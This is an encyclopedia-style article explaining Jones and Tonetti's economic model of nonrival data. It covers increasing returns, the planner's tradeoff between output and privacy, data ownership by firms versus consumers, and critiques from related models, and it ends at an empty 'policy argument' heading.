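# Jones and Tonetti's Model of Nonrival Data

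## Nonrival data and increasing returns

Jones and Tonetti's model of nonrival data is a mathematical model of an economy in which firms use customer data to improve their products. Charles I. Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, published it in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). They ask how widely firms should use data that many of them could use at once, and how ownership of the data affects how widely it is used in practice. They find that broad use can benefit society even after accounting for privacy, that firms may hoard the data they own because they fear competitors, and that consumer ownership can come close to the best outcome.

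### Rival, nonrival and excludable goods

A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. In the working paper that preceded the article, Jones and Tonetti (2019) give a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time as examples. A good is nonrival if any number of people or firms can use it at once without using it up. Their examples are a million labeled images, the human genome, the U.S. Census, and the data from 10,000 cars driving 10,000 miles. To illustrate the difference, they note that every auto worker needs her own tools and floor space, but if capital were nonrival, each worker could use the whole industry's stock of it at the same time.

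Excludability is distinct from rivalry. A good is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) treats rivalry as a purely technological attribute and excludability as a product of both technology and law. A parking space at a shopping center is rival, but in effect it is not excludable because policing it costs more than it is worth. Computer code is nonrival, and encryption or copyright can make it excludable.

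Data, like code, is nonrival but can be withheld. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places it between oil, which is rival, and sunlight, which is nonrival but cannot be withheld. Jones and Tonetti suspect that data is easier to withhold than ideas, since engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, while a firm can encrypt a large dataset and monitor access to it. They point out that the method of machine learning is public, but each carmaker gathers its own driving data and keeps it private. Veldkamp and Chung (2024), in *Data and the Aggregate Economy*, agree that data is less likely to leak than ideas, because a large dataset is too complex for a departing employee to remember.

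### Data and ideas

Jones and Tonetti credit Romer with the point that ideas are nonrival, and they add a distinction between ideas and data. They define information as any good that a string of ones and zeros can fully represent. An idea is information that consists of instructions for producing something, such as a blueprint or a recipe. Data is all other information, including driving records, medical records and location histories, which contain no such instructions but are useful in production. In economic terms, an idea is a production function, the rule that turns inputs into output, and data is a factor of production, one of the inputs.

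Self-driving cars illustrate the difference between data and ideas. The data consists of readings from cameras and other sensors, together with what expert drivers did in each situation. A machine learning algorithm uses these records to estimate a large number of parameters and predict what an expert would do next. The finished program is an idea, and a carmaker can install it in one car or a million. The distinction is less clear for DNA. In a footnote to the October 2018 draft, Jones and Tonetti concede that DNA is plainly a set of instructions, though medical researchers often treat genome sequences as data.

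Both a trained program and the data used to train it are nonrival. *Consumers should own their data*, a column by Jones and Tonetti for general readers, illustrates this with hospitals. A thousand hospitals can use the same trained program to read scans, and a thousand firms can train their own programs on the same scans. Growth theory since Romer had dealt with the first kind of nonrivalry, while Jones and Tonetti's model is mainly about the second.

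### Increasing returns

Production has increasing returns to scale when doubling every input more than doubles output. Romer's argument that nonrival inputs lead to this result rests on replication. Suppose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, and a factory with 100 workers produces 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles output using the same design. If the engineers had spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, doubling every input (design hours, factories and workers) would have tripled the total storage capacity produced.

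Jones and Tonetti replace the design with data. If F is output, D is data, X is the rival inputs and λ is any number above one, then F(D, λX) = λF(D, X), but F(λD, λX) > λF(D, X). In the 2018 draft, they illustrate this by noting that each worker could set up her own factory and still use all of the data.

### The simple model

Consider an industry with N varieties, each a distinct product from a single firm, such as the cars of Tesla, Uber and Waymo. Firm i employs L_i workers, uses an amount of data D_i, and produces

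Y_i = D_i^η L_i

The exponent η measures the importance of data. When a firm's data rises by one percent and its labor stays fixed, its output rises by η percent. Output includes quality. For example, a car can brake in an emergency with a little driving data, and with much more it may handle highways and bumper-to-bumper traffic.

Data is a by-product of consumption. Each unit that consumers buy yields one unit of data, so the customers of firm i generate Y_i units. The firm uses a fraction x of the data on its own variety (own use), and a fraction x̃ is open to other firms (broad use). Since all firms in the model are alike, the industry generates NY_i units of data altogether, of which x̃NY_i are open to everyone. Jones and Tonetti give a firm's own data the weight α and the common pool the weight 1−α:

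D_i = αxY_i + (1−α)x̃NY_i = [αx + (1−α)x̃N]Y_i

The model's distinctive features all come from the N inside that bracket, which appears because each firm uses the entire pool of data. If data were rival, the N firms would have to divide the pool, each would get x̃Y_i, and the N would cancel.

Output now depends on data and data on output. Suppose every firm hires one percent more workers. Output rises by one percent and so does data; the extra data raises output by a further η percent, which brings another η percent of data, which raises output by η² percent, and so on. The sum 1 + η + η² + … equals 1/(1−η), the multiplier. At η = 0.06 it is about 1.064, so one percent more labor ends up as 1.064 percent more output. At η = 1 or above the circle would never settle. Substituting the expression for data into the production function gives the same result in one step, with ν for employment per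 firm:

Y_i = ([αx + (1−α)x̃N]^η ν)^(1/(1−η))

It remains to add up the varieties. Consumers like variety, and how much they like it depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how readily they switch from one product to another. For identical firms the standard formula is Y = N^(σ/(σ−1)) Y_i. The exponent is greater than one, and more so when the products are poor substitutes. Dividing by the number of people, who are also the workers (L = νN), gives output per person:

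y = N^(1/(σ−1)) · ([αx + (1−α)x̃N]ν)^(η/(1−η))

Having more varieties thus raises output per person both through consumers' taste for variety, a result familiar since the 1970s, and through data.

With σ = 4 and η = 0.06, the exponents are 1/3 and about 0.064 (0.06/0.94). If a large N doubles while each firm keeps the same number of workers, the population also doubles, and variety alone multiplies output per person by 2^(1/3), a rise of about 26 percent. If no firm may use another's data (x̃ = 0), the bracket is just αx, which does not grow with N, so the 26 percent is the whole gain. If firms do use one another's data, αx is negligible beside (1−α)x̃N, so the bracket doubles too and output per person rises by a further 4.5 percent (a factor of 2^0.064), for a total gain of about 32 percent.

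The extra 4.5 percent is the gain from a single doubling. Opening up data in an economy of fixed size has a larger effect. With 100 varieties, equal weights (α = 1/2) and full own use, moving x̃ from zero to one raises the bracket from 0.5 to 50.5 and output per person by about 34 percent, not accounting for the loss of privacy.

The data effect is distinct from Romer's effect, because it remains without the increasing returns that each firm has in the main model. In the article's online appendix, Jones and Tonetti remove those returns by changing the production function to D_i^η L_i^(1−η), so that doubling a firm's data and labor exactly doubles its output. They still let every firm use the whole pool of data. The exponent η/(1−η) on the number of varieties remains, so it must come from the nonrivalry of data.

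The assumption that data is a by-product of sales is more questionable. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that firms also produce data on purpose, as Waymo does when it test-drives cars in artificial towns. Romer criticized earlier "learning by doing" models for assuming a fixed proportion between production and knowledge, which left no room for deliberate investment. The same criticism applies to data in this model, because a firm that loses exclusive use of its data cannot respond by collecting less per sale. Veldkamp and Chung see this as realistic, because transactions generate records whether or not anyone rewards the firm for them. That seems right for sales records but less so for a million labeled images, because someone has to do the labeling. In slides for a March 2020 talk, Jones and Tonetti list a weaker incentive to collect data among the possible drawbacks of forced sharing.

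### What the model leaves out

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the only thing data does is make products better. The model deliberately leaves out firms using data to find out which customers would pay more, and insurers using it to turn away the sick. Jones and Tonetti call these considerations important and say that they do not offer a complete accounting of the pros and cons of widely available data. They also leave out the use of data to make better decisions, such as what to stock or what price to set.

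Farboodi and Veldkamp (2024), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, argue that by putting data directly into productivity, Jones and Tonetti miss the tension between increasing and diminishing returns. In their own model, firms use data to forecast, and since a forecast error cannot fall below zero, the benefit of more data eventually runs out. The power function D^η does behave oddly in this respect, because at η = 0.06 a firm that doubles its data gains about 4.2 percent in output before any feedback, whether it starts with a thousand records or a trillion. Jones and Tonetti wrote in 2019 that they suspected their main results on productivity would hold even if the returns to data had a ceiling. They may well be right about the direction, but the gain could be smaller, since firms that already have plenty of data would benefit less from other firms' data.

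The model also omits computing power, and its only input besides data is labor. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) finds that existing production functions do not adequately capture how data works together with computing power and labor.

### Is data really nonrival?

The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a policy research center, argues that Jones and Tonetti are modeling specificity, the degree to which an asset is worth more inside one firm than outside it, rather than nonrivalry as they believe. When Caesars Entertainment went through bankruptcy, assessors valued its customer loyalty program at nearly $1 billion, more than any other asset in the dispute, yet an official report warned that another company would have trouble absorbing it. The center also cites interviews by Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of New York University, who asked engineers and executives what they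 could build with data exported from Facebook. The answer was not much, because the exports were too limited to recreate Facebook and too tailored to it for other purposes.

Even if other firms' data were useless, output in the model would be lower but still well defined, because with x̃ = 0 the firm still has D_i = αxY_i. The center is therefore mistaken in the part of its objection that says a term would fall to zero and leave the whole function undefined.

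The rest of the objection has force, but against the assumption, explicit in the 2020 slides, that any data is equally useful in all firms. The Caesars database is still nonrival in Romer's sense, since every hotel chain in the country could hold a copy without Caesars losing any of it. In the simple model, the weight α is the natural way to represent how specific data is to the firm that produced it. If α is 0.99 instead of 0.5 in the economy of 100 varieties above, opening up all data raises output per person by less than 5 percent instead of 34 percent. A study of Amazon by Patrick Bajari and colleagues, which Jones and Tonetti cite, provides some evidence for a high α. Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved with more weeks of data on that product, but hardly at all with the number of products in its category. However, that evidence is about forecasting within one retailer and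 may not carry over to driving or radiology, where firms are training programs for nearly the same task.

Another doubt is whether data keeps its commercial value when more firms have it. A firm may pay a good deal for data that its rivals lack but very little for data that they all have. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025), in *Data sales and data dilution*, model this difference while accepting that information is nonrival and costs almost nothing to copy. In the model, two firms make the same good and compete on price, and data lowers a firm's production cost. If only one firm has the data, it can undercut the other and keep a margin, but if both have it, competition removes that margin. The second copy therefore eliminates the commercial value of the first, although both firms still produce at the lower cost and their customers pay less. Liu and colleagues add that in some settings data may instead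 gain value as others acquire it.

Veldkamp and Chung make the same distinction. A widget is rival because two people cannot use the same one at once, not because the value of making widgets depends on how many other people make them. Accountants and lawyers sometimes use the term more loosely. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), a proposal for valuing company data, scores rivalry from zero to one and counts an exclusive license as making data rivalrous. In Romer's terms, such a license makes the data excludable, because a contract stops others from using data that could still serve everyone.

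In at least one case, one party's use of data does leave less for the next. Differential privacy adds noise to the answers computed from a dataset and caps how much those answers, taken together, may reveal about any one person. Each query uses up part of this cap, called the privacy budget. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that otherwise treats data as nonrival, names the privacy budget as an exception. Users who share a budget are rivals in the technical sense, although they use up the permitted loss of privacy and leave the records intact.

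## The social planner's choice between output and privacy

In the simple model, sharing data has no drawback, so the best policy is to open all data to every firm. The full model adds a drawback, the loss of privacy, and lets the number of firms change. Jones and Tonetti work out what a social planner would do in this model. The planner is an imagined decision-maker who assigns workers and data directly, without prices or property rights, to maximize consumers' welfare.

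### The full economy

A person's utility at any moment depends on consumption c and on how much of their data firms use. When all firms are alike, it is

u = log c − (κ/2)(x²/N) − (κ̃/2)x̃²

With log utility, a one percent rise in consumption adds the same amount to utility at any income. The privacy terms are quadratic, so each further percentage point of open data lowers utility more than the last. The weights κ and κ̃ measure how much people dislike own use and broad use, respectively. At κ̃ = 0.2, opening all data to all firms lowers utility as much as losing about 10 percent of consumption. The own-use term is divided by an extra N because only one firm sees that data, while N firms see the shared data.

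Jones and Tonetti use a single utility loss to represent every objection people might have to firms holding their data. They also simplify this loss by averaging over varieties, regardless of how much a person buys of each. Consumers in the model therefore gain no privacy by switching to a more discreet firm.

Shared data goes into a bundle B, and firm i uses D_i = αxY_i + (1−α)B. Output and data have the subscript i because they can in principle differ between firms. B has no subscript because data is nonrival, so every firm can use the same bundle without dividing it. Jones and Tonetti call this the most important feature of the model. The bundle grows in proportion to the number of firms contributing to it, so B = Nx̃Y_i.

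Data improves output only in the period that generates it, so the planner doesn't have to track a stock of data. The model has no capital either. Only the population and the number of varieties build up over time, with the population growing at a constant rate g_L. Designing a new variety takes χ units of labor, so every worker either makes existing products or designs new ones. In a market, sharing data makes a firm more likely to lose its variety to a rival, but the planner ignores this risk because only the ownership changes.

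### How much data to share

With L_p workers in production, total output is

Y = N^(1/(σ−1)) · [αx/N + (1−α)x̃]^(η/(1−η)) · L_p^(1/(1−η))

When N is large, αx/N is negligible, since a firm's own data is a tiny part of what it uses. A one percent rise in x̃ then raises output by η/(1−η) percent. Put differently, a small increase in x̃ adds (η/(1−η))/x̃ to the logarithm of consumption for each unit of increase, and it costs κ̃x̃ in privacy. The gain falls as x̃ rises and the cost grows, so they are equal at a single point:

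x̃ = √(η/((1−η)κ̃))

At η = 0.06 and κ̃ = 0.2, the planner shares 56 percent of all data. The square root in the formula makes this share fairly insensitive to tastes, so quadrupling the weight people put on privacy only halves it. When κ̃ is low enough, the formula gives a number above one and the planner shares everything. At η = 0.06, that happens once the privacy loss from full sharing is equivalent to less than about 3.2 percent of consumption.

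The same reasoning gives own use. Letting each firm use more of its own data adds only 1/N as much data as opening it to everyone, but the privacy cost is also divided by N. The N cancels, leaving

x = (α/(1−α)) · (κ̃/κ) · x̃

With α = 1/2 and equal privacy weights, x equals x̃. The planner would therefore stop a firm from using 44 percent of the data on its own customers, even though the firm needs nobody else's permission to collect it.

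The weight on a firm's own data, α, has no effect on x̃, which is odd because sharing should be worth less when data is highly specific to the firm that produced it. The effect is absent because the formula describes the limit of very many firms, where even a small weight on the common pool makes it far more important than the firm's own records. With 100 varieties and α = 0.99, solving the planner's problem without that approximation gives broad use of about 26 percent instead of 56 percent.

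### Firms and varieties

The planner also divides labor between production and design. In the output equation, one percent more production workers raises output by 1/(1−η) percent, and one percent more varieties, with the same production workforce, raises it by 1/(σ−1) percent. Employment per firm depends on the ratio of these two numbers:

ν = χρ(σ−1)/(1−η)

Here ρ is the rate at which consumers discount the future. New varieties are less attractive when designing them takes more labor, when consumers are impatient, and when varieties are close substitutes, so in these cases the planner chooses fewer and larger firms. The number of varieties is N = L/(χg_L + ν), because each variety needs ν workers for production, and designing enough new varieties to keep pace with the population takes another χg_L workers per existing variety. Firms therefore stay the same size while their number grows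 with the population. Jones and Tonetti think this is reasonable because the size distribution of American firms seems stable.

ν rises when data is more important (a higher η), because selling goods to customers generates data and design work does not. Jones and Tonetti write in their slides, "Entry does not create data." At η = 0.06, each firm has about 6 percent more workers than it would if data were useless.

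This result reverses in the appendix, where the production function is D_i^η L_i^(1−η) and firms have no increasing returns of their own. The planner's choice of x̃ stays the same, but employment per firm becomes χρ/(1/(σ−1) + η/(1−η)), which falls as η rises. With σ = 4 and η = 0.06, firms are 16 percent smaller than without data. They are smaller because extra workers in one firm now run into diminishing returns, so entry, by spreading workers over more firms, raises total output and therefore the total amount of data.

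### Long-run growth

In the long run x̃ and ν are constant, and the number of varieties grows as fast as the population. Consumption per person then grows at the rate

g = (1/(σ−1) + η/(1−η)) · g_L

The first term comes from consumers' taste for variety. The second comes from data, because a larger population supports more firms and every firm uses the data of all the others. With σ = 4, η = 0.06 and population growth of 2 percent a year, variety contributes 0.67 percentage points and data 0.13.

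If firms learn only from their own customers, the second term vanishes. A larger population then means more firms, but each has the same number of workers and customers as before, and so the same amount of data. The loss of 0.13 percentage points a year adds up to an income gap of about 14 percent after a century. A rule about who may use data therefore changes the growth rate as well as the level of income. Jones and Tonetti point out that this is unusual in a semi-endogenous model, where long-run growth depends on population growth and standard policies change only the level of income.

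Growth depends on whether the number of firms using each firm's data rises with the economy. Jones and Tonetti contrast selling data to ten other firms with selling it to a quarter of the firms in the industry. In an industry of 40 firms, the two are the same. In an industry of 4,000, selling to ten still gives each firm access to the data of ten others, while selling to a quarter gives it access to the data of 1,000. Selling to ten firms therefore leads to the same long-run growth as selling to none, although income is higher throughout.

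Jones and Tonetti add that broad sharing yields the full data term even if the number of firms grows more slowly than the population. Without sharing, the data term depends more on how fast the number of firms grows. If that number grew only with the square root of the population, each firm would get larger and learn more from its own customers, and half of the data term would remain.

The appendix's other alternative changes how a firm combines its own data with everyone else's. In the main model the two are perfect substitutes, while here they multiply:

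D_i = (xY_i)^α · (Nx̃Y_i)^(1−α)

The data term in the growth rate becomes (1−α)η/(1−η), half its former size when α = 1/2. The planner's formula for x̃ also gains a factor of (1−α) under the square root, so broad use falls from 56 to 40 percent at α = 1/2 and to less than 6 percent at α = 0.99. This is a more sensible response to firm-specific data than the main model's, but this version has its own weakness, since a firm with no outside data would produce nothing.

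### A ceiling on the returns to data

All of these growth rates rely on the power function D^η, whose returns have no ceiling. Returns do have one in the forecasting model of Farboodi and Veldkamp. A firm there has to choose a production technique, and the best technique keeps shifting. Data helps the firm forecast it, and the quality of its product falls with the square of its error. In their simplest version, expected quality is

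Ā − (1/Ω + σ_u²)

where Ω is the precision of the forecast and σ_u² is the variance of shocks that no data can predict. More data raises Ω, but quality can never exceed Ā − σ_u².

Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that data alone can sustain growth only if perfect forecasts make infinite output possible and nothing that matters for productivity is inherently unpredictable. They consider both conditions unrealistic. In their view, nonrivalry does not help, because it only makes data abundant, and abundant data has limited value.

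Jones and Tonetti replied that their results would probably survive a ceiling on quality, referring to the level of output. Adding a ceiling to their model suggests they were right about that. If firms don't share data, each has a fixed amount and its quality stays a fixed distance below the ceiling. Sharing lets each firm's data grow with the population, so its quality approaches the ceiling and people end up permanently richer.

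Near the ceiling, more data adds almost nothing, so sharing no longer raises growth permanently, and growth falls back to g_L/(σ−1), the rate without sharing. The planner also shares a smaller fraction of the data as the economy grows, because the benefit of sharing shrinks while the harm from lost privacy stays the same. If the shortfall in quality is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the optimal fraction x̃ is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of firms. With eight times as many firms, the planner would share half as large a fraction, but each firm would have four times as much data.

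The evidence on machine learning does not settle whether productivity has a ceiling. Jones and Tonetti fitted power functions to the error rates of image-recognition systems. In data from a Google study of 10 million to 300 million images, they found no sign of improvement leveling off. But an error rate can follow a power function toward zero whether or not productivity has a limit. If productivity is the inverse of the error rate, cutting errors from 2 percent to 1 percent doubles it. If productivity is the share of correct answers, the same improvement raises it by only about 1 percent, and very little further gain is possible. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that they have no particular reason to assume the inverse. The answer probably varies by product, since the last few errors matter more in a driverless car than in a photo album.

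### Data that accumulates or feeds research

Newer models drop other assumptions. In *The Nexus between Dataization and Technological Progress in General Equilibrium of Macroeconomics* (2025), which builds on Jones and Tonetti, data improves the technology that makes capital productive. Data still increases the returns to scale, but the increase depends on η multiplied by capital's exponent in production, so data matters less when that exponent is smaller.

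Letting data accumulate would not by itself change the growth rate in Jones and Tonetti's model. If firms kept old data, the stock would eventually grow as fast as the flow of new data, and output per person would grow at the same rate as before, from a higher level. But in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), capital also accumulates and can replace workers, and growth becomes explosive, with output reaching infinity in finite time. Firms in that model train AI systems on data from each task, and the data never depreciates because a system that has learned a task can always do it. The result holds even if returns to data diminish steeply and capital wears out quickly.

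A simplified case shows why. Once machines do nearly everything, output is roughly D^η times the capital stock. Data and capital both accumulate in proportion to output, so output rises with D^(1+η). Data therefore increases at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than one, which makes growth explosive. Unlike in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth no longer depends on population growth, and wages stagnate in the long run. But this result also requires unbounded returns to data. Farboodi and colleagues obtain them by treating productivity as the inverse of the error rate, possibly raised to some power, an assumption they call "substantial."

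Using data for research can restore permanent growth even with a ceiling. In an extension of their model, Farboodi and Veldkamp let data determine how much a product improves each period rather than how good it is. The ceiling then limits the size of each improvement, but the improvements add up. Broad sharing could therefore raise growth permanently, since firms with more data would make larger improvements. Farboodi and Veldkamp caution that this holds only if transaction data helps discover new technologies, which is more plausible for medical records than for grocery receipts.

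Research also needs people to interpret the data. In *Data processing growth model* (2026), people produce new ideas by processing data. In one of the model's two long-run regimes, their capacity to process data determines the growth rate, so generating more data or keeping it longer raises income but not its growth rate.

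## What markets do when firms or consumers own the data

A planner can order firms to share data, but in a market somebody has to own the data and decide to sell it. Jones and Tonetti analyze three cases in which firms own the data on their customers, consumers own it, or firms own it but the government bans them from selling it.

### Buying once and selling many times

Perfect competition does not work for data. If a trader could buy a dataset and sell copies of it at the market price, she would buy one copy and sell it an unlimited number of times. Jones and Tonetti originally hoped to model data traders as perfectly competitive but dropped the idea for this reason.

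They use a data intermediary instead, a business that buys data from its owners, bundles it and sells the bundle to every firm. The intermediary is a monopolist, but anyone could start a competing one at almost no cost, so it can charge only enough to break even. If it pays an owner p_s for a unit of data and resells that unit to N firms, each firm pays

p_b = p_s/N

If there are 100 firms, each pays one cent for data that the intermediary buys for a dollar. The owner receives the sum of what all the firms pay and so has a strong incentive to sell widely. Jones and Tonetti chose this arrangement to keep the intermediary's effect on the market small. An actual data broker would presumably keep a margin, which would give owners less reason to sell.

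### When firms own the data

A firm that owns its data uses all of it (x = 1), because more data raises its output and the loss of privacy falls on its customers. The model assumes that customers can't switch to a competitor that protects their privacy better. This probably makes firm ownership look worse than it is, because some real firms compete on privacy.

Selling data to others carries a risk for the firm. Jones and Tonetti assume that the more data a firm sells, the more likely it is to lose its variety to a new owner, a process economists call creative destruction. The annual rate of loss is

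δ(x̃) = (δ₀/2)x̃²

where δ₀ measures how dangerous it is to sell. The firm increases its sales until the extra revenue equals the extra expected loss:

p_s Y_i (1 − 1/ε) = δ₀x̃V_i

On the right, V_i is the market value of the firm and δ₀x̃ is the increase in the rate of loss as x̃ rises. On the left, ε is the elasticity of substitution between different firms' data. A firm has to lower its price a little to sell more data, but at the numerical example's value of ε = 50, this reduces the revenue by only 2 percent.

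The firm's value is its annual profit divided by ρ + δ(x̃), where ρ is again the consumers' discount rate. Substituting this into the condition gives

x̃_f = √(2Γρ/((2−Γ)δ₀)), where Γ = η(σ−1)/(ε/(ε−1) − ση)

Γ equals the firm's revenue from selling data, less that 2 percent, divided by its profit. It is about 0.23 when η = 0.06 and σ = 4. Firms therefore sell more data when data revenue is large relative to the profit at risk. They also sell more when ρ is high, because future profits then matter less, and when δ₀ is low.

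The privacy weight κ̃ does not appear in the formula, so a firm sells the same amount of data however much its customers care about privacy. Any privacy they have is a side effect of the firm limiting sales to avoid being displaced by a competitor. That motive is also a poor guide to social welfare, because displacement only changes who owns the variety.

### When consumers own the data

Consumers can sell two licenses for the same data. A Tesla driver can sell one license to Tesla for its own use and another to the intermediary, which bundles the data for every firm. If firms give equal weight to their own data and the bundle (α = 1/2), the second license earns N times as much as the first, because N firms pay for it.

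Consumers sell until the extra income no longer makes up for the lost privacy:

x̃_c = √((1/κ̃) · (η/(1−η)) · ((σ−1)/σ))

This is the planner's formula with the additional factor (σ−1)/σ. At σ = 4, consumers sell √0.75, or about 87 percent, of what the planner would share, and they restrict each firm's use of its own data in the same proportion. Consumers do not consider the risk of displacement because it falls on the firm.

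Consumers sell too little data because firms have some monopoly power. A firm must cut its price to sell more, so the extra output that data makes possible is worth less to the firm than to its customers, and the firm bids too little for the data. The shortfall is smaller when products are closer substitutes, and at σ = 10 consumers sell 95 percent of the planner's amount.

Payments for data do not by themselves make consumers richer, because firms raise their prices to account for the data each buyer can sell. At η = 0.06 and σ = 4, prices rise by about 4.8 percent. A $40,000 car would cost about $41,900, and the buyer would earn the difference back by selling the data. For a given number of firms, the higher prices exactly offset the income from data. Consumers benefit because wider use of data makes products better.

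### When the government bans sales

Under a ban on data sharing, x̃ is zero, and the economy loses the part of long-run growth that comes from shared data. The government can also limit each firm's use of the firm's own data, but it cannot set the limit at zero, because a firm with no data produces nothing in the model.

A law that lets people opt out of data sales could have much the same effect. If firms own the data and keep the proceeds, a consumer who opts out gains privacy and gives up no income, so in the model everyone would opt out.

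### Too few firms, and the subsidies that would help

Markets also produce the wrong number of firms. When the government bans data sales, each firm employs χρ(σ−1)/(1−ση) workers, whereas the planner's formula has 1−η in the denominator. At the values above, firms are 24 percent larger than the planner would choose, and there are fewer of them.

This distortion would disappear if data were useless. Because firms learn from their own customers, they have an extra reason to hire and expand, and a larger share of output goes to wages. Profits fall from 25 to 20 percent of output, which gives entrepreneurs less reason to bear the cost of designing a new variety. Data sales also affect entry through displacement, which makes an existing firm less valuable but gives entrants a chance to take over existing varieties. When ρ is higher than the rate of population growth, as in the numerical example,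 the gain to entrants is larger and data sales encourage entry.

In the online appendix, Jones and Tonetti show that two subsidies would make consumer ownership fully optimal. One is a subsidy on firms' revenue, which raises what they are willing to pay for data:

1 + s_y = 1/(η + (1−η)(σ−1)/σ)

This comes to about 31 percent, slightly below the 33 percent that would offset the markup if data played no role. The other is a subsidy on the cost of designing new varieties. It is about 7 percent with the 2019 working paper's parameters, after correcting a sign in the last formula of that part of the appendix. Jones and Tonetti do not include a tax to pay for the subsidies.

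### Why ownership matters at all

According to the Coase theorem, who first owns a resource does not affect how people use it, provided they can bargain freely and enforce any agreement. A carmaker worried about competitors could pay its customers for exclusive rights to their data. At the right price they would accept, and the carmaker would hoard the data as if it had been the original owner.

Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that consumers cannot commit to selling their data to only one firm, either because the law forbids exclusive contracts or because nobody can enforce the promise. This problem arises only with nonrival goods, since a person who sells an apple no longer has it to sell again. In their March 2020 slides, Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms cannot commit to not using the data they acquire. Without this second assumption, customers could pay a firm for privacy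 even when the firm owned the data.

As evidence, Jones and Tonetti point to news reports of firms using or selling data contrary to their stated policies. These reports support the assumption about firms but are not evidence about consumers, whose promises look easier to enforce. A car sends its records to the carmaker, so a driver would need the carmaker's cooperation to sell them elsewhere. The carmaker could write exclusivity into the sales contract and refuse to hand over a copy. In their column for general readers, Jones and Tonetti describe people as already granting exclusive rights to their data in partial exchange for Gmail and Tesla cars.

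Giving consumers legal title to the data would therefore probably not be enough. The law would also have to void exclusive contracts and make firms hand over the data in usable form. Much of the benefit would then come from rules about access. Hal Varian, an economist whom Jones and Tonetti cite, suggests that access may matter more than ownership.

### Does selling data really lead to displacement?

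Jones and Tonetti also assume that selling data makes a firm more likely to lose its business, a link they say enters their model "somewhat mechanically." They need this assumption because each firm in the model is too small for its data to strengthen its competitors noticeably, so firms would otherwise have no reason to hold data back. The function they chose is odd in that a firm that sells no data is never displaced, and the risk depends on how much a firm sells but not on who buys. A carmaker presumably risks more by selling its records to another carmaker than to a city planner.

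Firms would still hoard data if selling it raised their risk of displacement much less than Jones and Tonetti assume. They set δ₀ at 0.4, so a firm that sells all its data faces a 20 percent annual rate of displacement. With their other parameters unchanged, firms would share as much data as the planner only if δ₀ were about 0.02, which lowers that rate to 1 percent. If δ₀ were lower still, firms would sell more than the planner wants and consumers would lose too much privacy.

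A firm may also hoard data to protect its profit margin. In Liu and colleagues' model, a firm loses that margin if it shares data with a competitor, even though nobody takes over its business. Jones and Tonetti may understate the harm from hoarding, because in their model the new owner of a variety never improves it. They suggest that future work use a "quality ladder" model, in which new firms displace old ones by making better products. In such a model, hoarding could delay those improvements.

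### When firm ownership may be better

Dosis and Sand-Zantman (2020), in *The Ownership of Data*, find a reason to let firms own data that Jones and Tonetti do not model. They study a single firm whose service generates data as people use it. Raw data provides only part of its potential value, and the firm has to process it, at a cost, to obtain the rest. Ownership matters in their model only because they assume that contracts cannot cover the processing and sale of data. They make this assumption because a court may be able to tell whether a firm uses personal information, but not exactly what the firm extracts or how it processes it.

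If the firm owns the data, it sells all of it, and the heaviest users cut back on the service to protect their privacy. If users own the data, they sell less of it, but the firm has no reason to process data it doesn't own, so users receive only the value of the raw data. Dosis and Sand-Zantman show that when data is not very valuable, both the firm and its users prefer users to own it. When data is valuable, both prefer the firm to own it, because the firm then lowers its subscription fees to encourage use.

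They also let the firm offer a version of the service that collects no further data. Adding this option to firm ownership makes both the firm and its users better off. This combination is also better than user ownership if users cannot earn anything from their data or if the data is valuable enough.

Dosis and Sand-Zantman leave out the gains from many firms using the same data, while Jones and Tonetti leave out processing. A rough way to combine the two is to assume in Jones and Tonetti's model that a record sold by a consumer is less useful than one processed by the firm that collected it. With the 2019 parameters, consumer ownership would remain better than firm ownership until a consumer's record was only about a third as useful as a processed one. The loss from not processing the data would therefore have to be large to reverse their result, at least where other firms can use the data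 nearly as well as the firm that collected it.

### When one person's data reveals another's

Privacy spillovers are a more serious problem for consumer ownership. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) show that people who own their data may sell too much of it, because each person's data also reveals something about others.

In their opening example, a platform values information about each of two users at 1. The first user values her privacy at 0.5 and the second at v. Suppose the two are so similar that data about one reveals almost everything about the other. The first user is willing to sell because the platform values her information more than she does. Her sale exposes the second user, who then has almost nothing left to protect and sells for close to zero. That sale exposes the first user, so the price of her data also falls to nearly zero. The total gain is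 (1 − 0.5) + (1 − v), or 1.5 − v, so society would be better off without a data market if v exceeds 1.5.

The low price of data in this example is a poor measure of how much people value privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the problem can arise even when both users value privacy equally. If the two users' data are nearly perfectly correlated, the platform can induce both to sell even when each values her privacy at almost four times what the platform gains. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem.

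Jones and Tonetti's model has a single representative consumer, so one person's data sales cannot harm other people. Adding such spillovers would lead consumers to sell more, whereas monopoly power makes them sell too little. If a quarter of the harm from each sale fell on other people, the two distortions would cancel at σ = 4, and consumers would sell the planner's amount. If three-quarters of the harm fell on others, consumers would sell about 98 percent of their data, while the planner would choose 56 percent.

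An experiment that Jones and Tonetti cite suggests that people may disregard the harm to others. Susan Athey and colleagues found that most of the MIT students they surveyed would give up the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza. Jones and Tonetti mention this as a sign that people give up privacy for small rewards, but the students were also giving up their friends' privacy.

How serious the problem is depends on the type of data. The platform in Acemoglu and colleagues' model profits from predicting what individuals are like, whereas Jones and Tonetti focus mainly on data that improves a product and can be useful even when anonymous. Spillovers are probably small for road images used to train a self-driving car, but they can be large for a genome, which reveals a good deal about the person's relatives. For such cases, Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a third party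 transform each person's data before the platform receives it, removing what it reveals about others. They consider taxes tailored to each person impractical, though these could also work in theory.

### The policy argument

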